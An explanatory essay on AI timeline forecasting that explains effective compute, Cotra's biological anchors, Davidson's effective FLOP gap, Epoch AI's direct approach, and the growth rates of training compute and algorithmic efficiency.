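# How much compute and algorithmic progress lies between solving mathematics benchmarks and transformative research

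## What the gap is and the units it is measured in

An effective compute gap is an estimate of how much more computing power, or how much better training methods, AI models would need to do some harder kind of work. One such gap is between solving hard mathematics problems and doing research that transforms science or AI itself. Within a few years, language models went from failing school mathematics to earning top scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and producing proofs of open problems. Forecasters who want to predict when models will do transformative research have to define it, then estimate how large the gap is and how fast the field is closing it. They usually state the gap in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten.

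### Contest problems and research problems

How many positive whole numbers n below 1,000 make n² + 1 divisible by 5? The answer is 400. Contest problems are usually much harder, but they too give the solver everything needed in a few lines. The setter knows that a solution exists, and a marker can check the result against a key. Olympiad problems require a full proof, so a trained grader has to check the work, but the grader still has a known solution to work from. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six Olympiad problems under competition-like conditions, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than thirty countries. Later systems did better.

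Unlike solving a benchmark problem, research includes choosing the question and finding out whether the answer holds up. Suppose an AI researcher suspects that a change to a network's design would make training cheaper. The researcher must first decide whether the idea deserves a month of work. Testing it then takes training runs that cost money and occupy chips that other projects need. A gain in a small run may vanish in a large one, and a disappointing result may be due to the idea or to the code. Bengio and colleagues say that tests of AI research skill leave out bottlenecks such as ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether an improvement worked. Forecasters call the skill of choosing questions and experiments "research taste". Open problems in mathematics fall somewhere between benchmark problems and this kind of research. Experts may fail to solve one for decades, but somebody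 has already stated it, and a proof settles it.

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, summarising a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gives another reason why length matters. A model learns a task from a huge number of tries, and a million tries at an hour-long task take far more compute than a million tries at a one-second task. Breaking the long task into short ones avoids this. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce an essay by doing so repeatedly, without a million practice essays. The compute needed to train a model to do research therefore depends heavily on whether research can be broken up in the same way. Parts of it clearly can, such as coding an experiment or checking a calculation. Choosing the question is harder to practise in isolation, because the evidence that it was a good choice may arrive only when the project is over.

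### Different finish lines

Transformative research capability is the ability to take research from question to result without human researchers, well enough to greatly speed up a whole field. Forecasters have defined this more precisely in several ways, so the dates they predict refer to different events.

The oldest of these terms is "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, AI would qualify if it could fulfil every necessary function of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. But it could also qualify without making any discoveries, by doing most of the world's paid jobs or through surveillance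 or weapons. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, later conceded that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra explained that economic growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1% after it, so she set the threshold for transformative AI at another tenfold acceleration. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts the resulting threshold at 20–30% growth in world output a year. At 25%, the world economy doubles about every three years.

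Newer definitions are more closely tied to the work of AI companies. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group called the AI Futures Project, has separate milestones for coding, AI research and expert work in general. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be* starts from its own milestone, ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation").

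| Finish line | What the AI must be able to do | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Keep an AI project moving as fast with no human coders as it would move with human coders and no AI, on 5% of the project's compute | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Show the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher, on 1% of the company's compute, and also pass the AC test | AI Futures Project |
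| ASARA | Replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster | Forethought |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months' preparation and a large technology company's resources | AI Futures Project |
| PASTA | Automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology | Karnofsky |
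| Transformative AI | Bring about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Karnofsky |

An AC alone falls short of transformative research capability because it carries out experiments faster but people still decide which ones to run. A SAR makes that decision too, but only for AI software, so a company could have one without being any nearer to automating a biology laboratory. The SAR test requires the judgement of the very best researcher, whereas under the ASARA test systems need only be as capable as the people they replace, because they make up the difference in quantity, with 900 times the thinking per person.

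These differences affect the forecast dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, yet give only a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Wording alone can shift dates even more. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The 69-year gap is hard to justify, and the most likely explanation is that respondents had not thought about either milestone for very long. Comparing one forecaster's date for transformative AI with another's date for an AC is therefore not very informative.

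### The units

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into making a model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research institute that keeps the main public database of such figures, gives a rule of thumb for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

Parameters are the adjustable connection strengths in the network, and the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The factor is 6 because running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with one billion parameters once on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. When a developer keeps the parameter and token counts private, the institute can instead multiply the number of chips by their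 peak speed, the training time and the fraction of peak speed they reach, typically 30–50%.

Epoch AI estimates that training the 2017 translation model that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost eight OOMs more.

Inference compute is the compute a model uses when it answers. The billion-parameter model above needs about two billion operations for every token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes 10¹² FLOP. If it first writes out 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the compute rises a hundredfold, and on hard mathematics the answer is often better. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics, software and science to longer reasoning of this kind. A model's ability is therefore no longer fixed when training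 ends, and the same model can be near a research milestone or far from it depending on how much compute its users are willing to use per question.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links training inputs to prediction error, meaning how badly the model guesses the next token. A simple form is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the error, C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Take α = 0.05 purely as an illustration. Each extra OOM of compute then cuts the error above the floor by about 11%, and six OOMs cut it in half. What half the error would mean for a model's ability to do research, the formula leaves entirely open. Epoch AI notes that scaling laws can also predict gains on benchmarks as developers enlarge a given family of models, but that the prediction gets worse once the models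 differ in design or data. Particular skills can also appear abruptly: models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, as Bengio and colleagues recount.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. If last year's methods needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some score and this year's need 2.5 × 10²⁴, the gain is fourfold, or 0.6 OOMs. GPT-5 is a real example. Bengio and colleagues judge that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it beats on a range of benchmarks. To measure the trend, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes a model's capability level, finds later models that matched it with successively less compute, and fits a line through them if there are at least three. It also examines how much capability rises when the compute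 budget is held constant.

Effective compute combines physical compute and algorithmic efficiency in one number. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* describes it as the physical FLOP a developer would have needed for the same performance without the improvement in algorithms. A lab that spends 10²⁶ FLOP using methods ten times as efficient as those of a reference year has 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. This conversion works well for methods that save compute but is less reliable for methods that make something newly possible, since the old methods might not have achieved it with any amount of compute.

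The last term is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage of training that follows the main one. For example, a model might make 64 attempts at the problem about n² + 1, and a program would compare each final answer with 400. If ten match, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make reasoning like that in those ten attempts more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a developer can repeat this over enormous numbers of problems. The method requires answers that a program can check, and mathematics and computer code provide many of them.

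### Dividing the gap by the rate

With these units, the basic forecast is one line of arithmetic:

years remaining = gap in OOMs ÷ (yearly OOMs from compute + yearly OOMs from algorithms)

The two rates can be added when measured in OOMs because effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold in a year (0.65 OOMs) and algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient (0.5 OOMs), effective compute grows about 14-fold (1.15 OOMs).

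The figures below are illustrative. The compute rate of 0.65 orders of magnitude a year is within the range of four- to fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI recommends in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* as a summary of the recent trend. The gaps are round numbers and don't correspond to particular milestones.

| Gap | Years at 0.65 + 0.5 OOMs a year | Years at 0.65 + 1.0 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
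| 3 OOMs | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 OOMs | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 9 OOMs | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Small disagreements about compute growth hardly matter. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives fivefold growth a year, or 0.7 OOMs, and using that in place of 0.65 shortens the 5.2 years to 5.0. Doubling the algorithmic rate shortens the time to close a 6-OOM gap by about a year and a half. An error of three OOMs in the gap itself changes the estimate by 2.6 years at the slower rate. The starting point can also be uncertain. Epoch AI has to estimate GPT-4's training compute from second-hand reports, and for estimates of that kind it allows a factor of 31 either way, which is 1.5 OOMs, or 1.3 years at the slower rate. Uncertainty about the endpoint adds to this.

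### Where the arithmetic can fail

The size of the gap may be unknown. Nobody has trained a SAR, so forecasters infer how much effective compute one would take, for instance by comparing it with the human brain or by extending a trend in test results. The AI Futures Model of 2025 extended the trend in time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. How fast that trend will bend upwards is a matter of judgement. METR, which produces the time-horizon measurements, points out in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this one parameter could move the arrival of an AC from 2028 to 2049, a spread that better estimates of the growth rates would not remove.

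The rates may also change. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI's *Longest Training Run* warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with more chips. If the illustrative compute growth rate of 0.65 OOMs per year fell by a third, the 6-OOM gap would take 6.4 years to close instead of 5.2.

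Algorithmic progress is less steady than a yearly rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, counted in OOMs, to a single change, replacing an older network design with the transformer. The gains also depend on scale. In a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, they might be no more than a factor of 20, which is less than the improvement in hardware. If this is right, the two terms in the denominator are not independent. Part of what looks like better algorithms comes from using more compute, so slower growth in compute would slow both.

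AI, however, shortens the time by speeding up progress. Lifland and colleagues infer from measurements at Anthropic that progress there is already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. At that pace, the 5.2 years would shrink to about three, or less if the acceleration keeps growing.

The most serious possibility is that the missing ingredient is something other than compute. Karnofsky grants that Cotra's method treats computing power as the bottleneck, and that it may prove prohibitively hard to set up training so that a model gets a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter. A program can check a solution to a contest problem against the known answer, but a three-year research programme comes with nothing comparable to check against, and more chips do not supply it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project names two other candidates, learning continuously on the job and learning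 from little data, though he is unimpressed by most claims of this kind because one supposed limit after another has given way over the past decade. That record is a fair reason to expect that some of the missing skills will come with scale. For any that do not, a gap in OOMs has no meaning, and dividing it by a growth rate gives a date for something that more compute alone would never deliver.

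## Theoretical estimates of the compute that research-level AI needs

Forecasters can't directly measure how much compute research-level AI will need because it doesn't exist yet, so they have tried to estimate it from things they can measure. One is the human brain, which shows that some finite amount of computation is enough to produce a scientist. Another is the scaling law, which shows how quickly a model's writing approaches human writing as compute grows. Both approaches give an estimate in FLOP, which forecasters then convert into a date using growth rates.

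### Six guesses from biology

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Her main formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time it needs to process as much material as a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters. The number of training examples is K × P^α, where K and α are constants that describe how existing networks behave, and α is around 0.8. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before feedback shows whether a change to the model improved it.

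Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then multiplied by 10 on the assumption that engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution, so F is 10¹⁶. A neural network of the time, running at human speed, would perform between 0.1 and 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She chose about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. With these values, training takes very roughly 10³⁰ FLOP for each subjective second of horizon.

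The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. Training would take 10³⁰ FLOP if one second per example is enough, as in predicting the next word, and about 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP if the model needs a year per example.

Cotra's argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. The training methods of 2020 fell far short of this: GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, and was still less useful than a person in nearly every job involving language. Evolution did produce efficient learners, but with feedback only once per generation. The arguments for a shorter horizon are that people can reward a step immediately if they expect it to help later, that some long tasks break into short ones, and that some skills carry over from small problems to large ones, as the rules of arithmetic do.

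A toy calculation in the report shows how much the required compute depends on the share of training examples that can be short. Suppose a share q of the examples can last one second, the same share of the remainder ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. Lowering q from 80% to 20% lengthens the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and raises the required compute by more than five orders of magnitude.

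Cotra therefore split the brain-sized network into three versions by horizon and added three other "anchors", as she called these biological reference points.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
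| Genome | Brain-like computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

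The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The weights are judgements, but Cotra gave reasons for them. A brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years, ten times the compute DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. Cotra argued that if this were enough, some company would already have made a fortune from it, so she gave less weight to amounts below 10²⁷ FLOP. She also argued that if the genome anchor were right, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person should have cost about $2.25 million, but nobody had built one despite various attempts. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, the evolution anchor treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm and assumes that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time.

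*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined estimate from these anchors covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and argues that it should therefore reduce a reader's uncertainty very little. That seems right for the amount of compute, but the objection is weaker for the date, because exponential growth crosses an order of magnitude every year or two.

### From FLOP to a date

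Cotra estimated a date by comparing the compute requirement in each year with the largest training run anyone could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a total reduction of two to five OOMs.

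As a rough example, in 2050 a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1% of American output would be around $500 billion, enough for a run of 2 × 10³² FLOP. Better algorithms would have cut the medium-horizon requirement a thousandfold, to an affordable 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, but the long-horizon anchor would still be out of reach at about 10³⁴. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 (which she rounded to 2050) and almost 80% by 2100.

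Two years later she moved it to 2040, with about a 15% chance by 2030 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Her most important reason was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, whereas she had been picturing a model that could do nearly all remote work, including science. If AI made the field ten times faster, ten years of remaining work would take one. AI research also seemed unusually easy to learn with short horizons, so a model might not need to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected.

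The date therefore moved from 2050 to 2040 partly because the two estimates are for different milestones. The 2050 date was for AI that could do the work of scientists in general, while the 2040 date allows for AI that automates AI research first and other sciences through that.

### Why the date came out too late

By 2026 many forecasters thought even 2040 looked late, although much of Cotra's report had held up. Compute had driven progress, spending had grown about as Cotra predicted, and larger models had kept improving. In February 2026 Alexander asked, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, why the report's date was still about twenty years too late. He blamed its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed about 1.3-fold a year, but the rate was 3.0-fold according to figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data.

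Cotra relied mainly on a single study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 result halved every 16 months. She slowed that rate, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task nobody has trained a model to do. Alexander argues that she should have sped the rate up instead, because image classification was an easy task whose simplest improvements people had already found, whereas frontier models still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had said that this was the part of her model she had spent the least time on.

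Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, so the gap was about 11.5 orders of magnitude. Dividing this gap by constant growth rates gives the following dates.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute a year | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6-fold | 2041 |
| Algorithms at 3.0-fold, but with Cotra's ceiling of three OOMs | 8.3-fold, then 2.8-fold | 2039 |
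| Algorithms at 3.0-fold, no ceiling | 8.3-fold | 2032–33 |
| All of Crox's figures | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

The first row gives a date earlier than 2052 because it assumes constant rates, with no limits on spending or algorithms, and leaves out the anchors that require more compute. In the second row, algorithms improve threefold a year and reach a three-OOM ceiling by 2026, after which all further growth comes from hardware and spending. Correcting the rate alone therefore saves less than two years. Nearly all of the eight-year gain depends on also removing the ceiling, which Alexander does not mention in his diagnosis. The forecast thus depends as much on whether algorithms can keep improving at this pace for roughly another three OOMs as on how fast they have improved so far.

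The largest known training run in 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With five years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, that is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. This exceeds the lifetime anchor but is about two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor and a little over five below the medium-horizon anchor.

Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has already been ruled out, because METR finds that models can complete tasks that take people hours, yet transformative AI has not arrived. This inference is weak because Cotra's horizon is the delay before feedback in training, while METR measures the length of tasks that a finished model can do. A model trained on short steps may well complete long tasks, which was one of Cotra's own arguments for taking short horizons seriously.

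One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation for the late date. Social pressure, the commenter argued, had more or less fixed the answer in advance, and a higher rate of algorithmic progress would have led to changes elsewhere in the model until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander replied that Cotra had few other studies to choose from, and that even rounding the image-classifier figure up would have left the date far too late. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision had shortened the timeline through about five other changes, so the model had plenty of room for adjustment. Neither can prove the point, but a model with this many free inputs can produce almost any date in the century, which is a reason to trust its structure more than its median date.

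### Does biology tell us anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued mainly that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared computers with the brain in 1988 and predicted human-level AI for 2010–2020, and Yudkowsky thought Cotra's report repeated Moravec's mistake with more parameters. He thought the first successful design would probably come from a method nobody yet knew, and might not have the properties she was estimating. He was also suspicious of her median because it was thirty years away, and under a half-joking rule called Platt's Law, AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years out.

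Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report never assumed AI would arrive by the brute-force route whose cost it estimated. He argued that by the time a developer can afford to train a brain-sized network by trial and error, somebody will probably have used that route or found a cheaper one. The calculation therefore gives a soft upper bound on the date, and an unforeseen method can only make the date earlier. He added that Moravec's forecast looks impressive next to the common view in 1988 that nothing of the kind was coming.

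Karnofsky concedes more in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thinks developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI in the way the report describes, and that compute is probably not the only major obstacle. He still uses the report to estimate a probability of transformative AI of at least 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He has little sympathy for estimates above 50% by 2036.

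The bound holds only if brute force would work at all, and Yudkowsky doubted it. He wrongly suspected that a scaled-up GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have improved far beyond that level and have proved famous open problems. This progress came partly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which Cotra's model did not measure. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders count these as the new methods he predicted, while Alexander regards them as a change in the trend too small to count as a new paradigm. Yudkowsky was right, though, to expect AI well before 2050, either because existing methods would succeed early or because people would find better ones.

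Karnofsky's reading still holds, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he drew. An affordable brute-force route limits how late transformative AI is likely to arrive, but not how early. His 50% ceiling for 2036 rested instead on a general reluctance to make bold claims without strong evidence. That ceiling is the part of his argument that has held up worst, and it is hard to reconcile with Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

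### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a report on takeoff speeds that estimates the "effective FLOP gap". This is the extra effective compute between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. His best guess was about four orders of magnitude. He estimated that full automation would take around 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which puts the 20% mark at around 10³².

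Davidson had to estimate the gap largely by analogy, and the analogies disagree. Some of the evidence suggests a narrow gap. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. If training data grows in proportion to model size, a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train, so the difference between a chimpanzee and a scientist might correspond to a single order of magnitude of training compute. Brain size also differs only modestly between people whose abilities differ greatly. An AI that really does a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, as tasks within people's jobs, must already be fairly general.

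Other evidence suggests a wide gap. Compared with humans, AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so it could manage the first fifth of tasks long before the last. Tasks also differ in how long a model must wait for feedback, and the medians of Cotra's short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. If a fifth of tasks can be learned from quick feedback and the hardest need feedback over months, four orders of magnitude may be too few.

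The main objection is that nobody can say exactly when AI reaches the start of the gap. A model may do most of a task and still need a person for the rest, and whether it "readily" does the task then depends on how much reorganising an employer will accept. Davidson responds by treating the gap as a range and working out the consequences. At Crox's 10.7-fold annual growth, one order of magnitude takes about a year, four take just under four years, and eight take nearly eight. If growth doesn't slow, a large error in the gap therefore changes the end date by a few years.

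Davidson's model also let AI speed up its own development as it crossed the gap. According to Alexander, this brought the median date for human-level AI forward from 2053 to 2043. Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's data for all the inputs and got 2030.

### The direct approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a "direct approach" to estimating compute requirements that doesn't rely on biology. They argued that if a model can write research papers that no expert can tell from those of human scientists, it can do whatever scientists do in writing them. They used a scaling law to estimate how much compute such a model would need.

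The best-known such law comes from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is again the prediction error, E is its floor, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The reducible error, L − E, is also the average weight of evidence per token that a text is human, for an ideal judge reading a human text. This judge knows exactly how likely each token is to come from a person and from the model, so each token shifts the odds towards one or the other. The weight of evidence is the change in the natural logarithm of those odds.

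Evidence from successive tokens adds up. A judge who starts with even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2. The length of text needed is therefore about

tokens needed ≈ 2.2 / (L − E)

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, its reducible error is about 0.25, so an ideal judge would need only about nine tokens.

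To make the judge read ten times as much, the developer has to cut the reducible error to a tenth. Both terms must shrink tenfold:

- N^0.34 must grow tenfold, so N grows by 10^(1/0.34) = 10^2.94, or about 870 times.
- D^0.28 must grow tenfold, so D grows by 10^(1/0.28) = 10^3.57, or about 3,700 times.

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so it grows by a factor of 10^(2.94 + 3.57) = 10^6.5, or roughly three million. A paper of 9,000 tokens is a thousand times longer than the nine tokens above, so it requires three such increases, one for each factor of ten. Starting from Chinchilla's 6 × 10²³ FLOP, they bring the total to about 2 × 10⁴³ FLOP, more than the median of Cotra's evolution anchor.

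Human readers are not ideal judges, so Barnett and Besiroglu include a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text an expert needs than the ideal judge. A factor of ten removes one of the three steps and gives an estimate of about 6 × 10³⁶ FLOP, while a factor of a hundred gives 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The estimate therefore depends less on the scaling law than on how observant scientists are, which would have to be measured in experiments on people.

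Even the lower figures are upper bounds, because the test is stricter than research requires. A model might fail it by proving a theorem in a style that an expert would immediately recognize as not human, even though the proof was valid. The calculation also covers only imitation of human text with 2022 methods. Better algorithms, reinforcement learning on checkable problems or longer reasoning at the time of use could all achieve the same ability with less compute.

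One objection is that the fitted formula is too imprecise for this extrapolation. At 9,000 tokens the reducible error would be about 0.00025, while the original fit gives the floor only to two decimal places, as 1.69. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and estimated the floor at about 1.82 and the exponents at about 0.35 and 0.37. With those exponents, making the text ten times longer multiplies the required compute by about 10^5.6 instead of 10^6.5. Over three tenfold increases in length, this difference alone lowers the compute estimate by nearly three OOMs.

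A more basic objection is that a finished paper leaves out most of the research. It describes the experiment that worked but omits the months of failed attempts, so a model could learn to write convincing papers about experiments that never happened. Barnett and Besiroglu's reasoning can meet this objection with a stricter judge who also checks the results, since a model that still passes must have got them right. But the scaling law comes from ordinary text, where predicting the next token requires no laboratory work. Applying the bound to research as a whole would require a similar law for records of the work itself, including the failed attempts, and far more of those records than scientists have kept.

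## How fast compute and algorithms are improving

Predicting when a compute requirement will be met takes two growth rates, one for training compute and one for algorithmic progress. Researchers know the growth rate of training compute fairly well, at least up to early 2025. Central estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to twentyfold a year, and part of what they measure may actually be growth in compute.

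### Where the extra compute comes from

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Larger runs use more chips, faster chips and more time, and Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each using data from 2018 onwards.

| Component | Growth a year | OOMs a year | Share of the growth |
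|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 0.23 | 40% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 0.15 | 27% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 0.18 | 33% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6, a little less than the 4.2-fold growth Epoch AI found when it measured total compute directly. The two figures differ because data on one component or another is missing for many models.

By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of a frontier training run rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much computing speed each year. Together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth. Counted in orders of magnitude, about three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and a quarter from more computing speed per dollar.

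Outsiders have little data on closed models after early 2025, and the largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the trend had continued, someone would by now have trained a model with about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4. Someone may have done so privately, but in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that nobody would do a new pre-training run (the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) of even 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

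Company budgets are a more recent check. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending also covers experiments and serving customers, so it is only an upper limit on what the companies spent on a training run.

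### What could slow it before 2030

A training run can be too long, because a developer that starts now is committed to today's chips and methods, while a rival that starts later can use better ones and may overtake it. Suppose both aim to finish on the same day. The work done grows in proportion to the length of the run, t, in years, but starting earlier multiplies the quality of the chips and methods by e^(−gt), where g is the combined yearly growth of hardware and algorithms in natural logarithms. The product, t × e^(−gt), is largest when t = 1/g.

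Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.4, so the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run lengths then stopped growing and developers did nothing to compensate, fivefold growth in compute would drop to about 3.6-fold.

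The best length for a training run depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, it falls to 4.6 months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that runs can already take three months or more, so at that rate of progress developers have little to gain from longer ones. The calculation assumes that developers can't improve their methods partway through a run, which is probably too strict.

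Construction time also limits how fast compute can grow, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At that rate, the computing power of the largest data centre would grow only about 2.2-fold a year.

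An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak. If all of Colossus 2 were used for a single nine-month training run at 40% of its peak, it would deliver about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 1.5 OOMs more than Grok 4's training used. Hyperion, run the same way, would deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 1.8 OOMs more than Grok 4. Companies can use more compute by spreading a run over several sites, though they lose some efficiency.

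The leading AI labs also compete for chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power each year, while the world total tripled in 2025, so the leading labs grew partly by taking a larger share. If both labs grew fourfold a year while the world total tripled, their share would rise from 20% to 80% within five years. But the computing power of newly sold chips now grows only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the world total slows to that pace, the labs would reach 80% in about three years, at the end of 2028.

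After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. To sustain fourfold annual growth while chips improve 1.49-fold a year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 every year. Its spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it spent $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to spend more than $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of current world output. Nobody will spend that much unless AI has transformed the economy by then.

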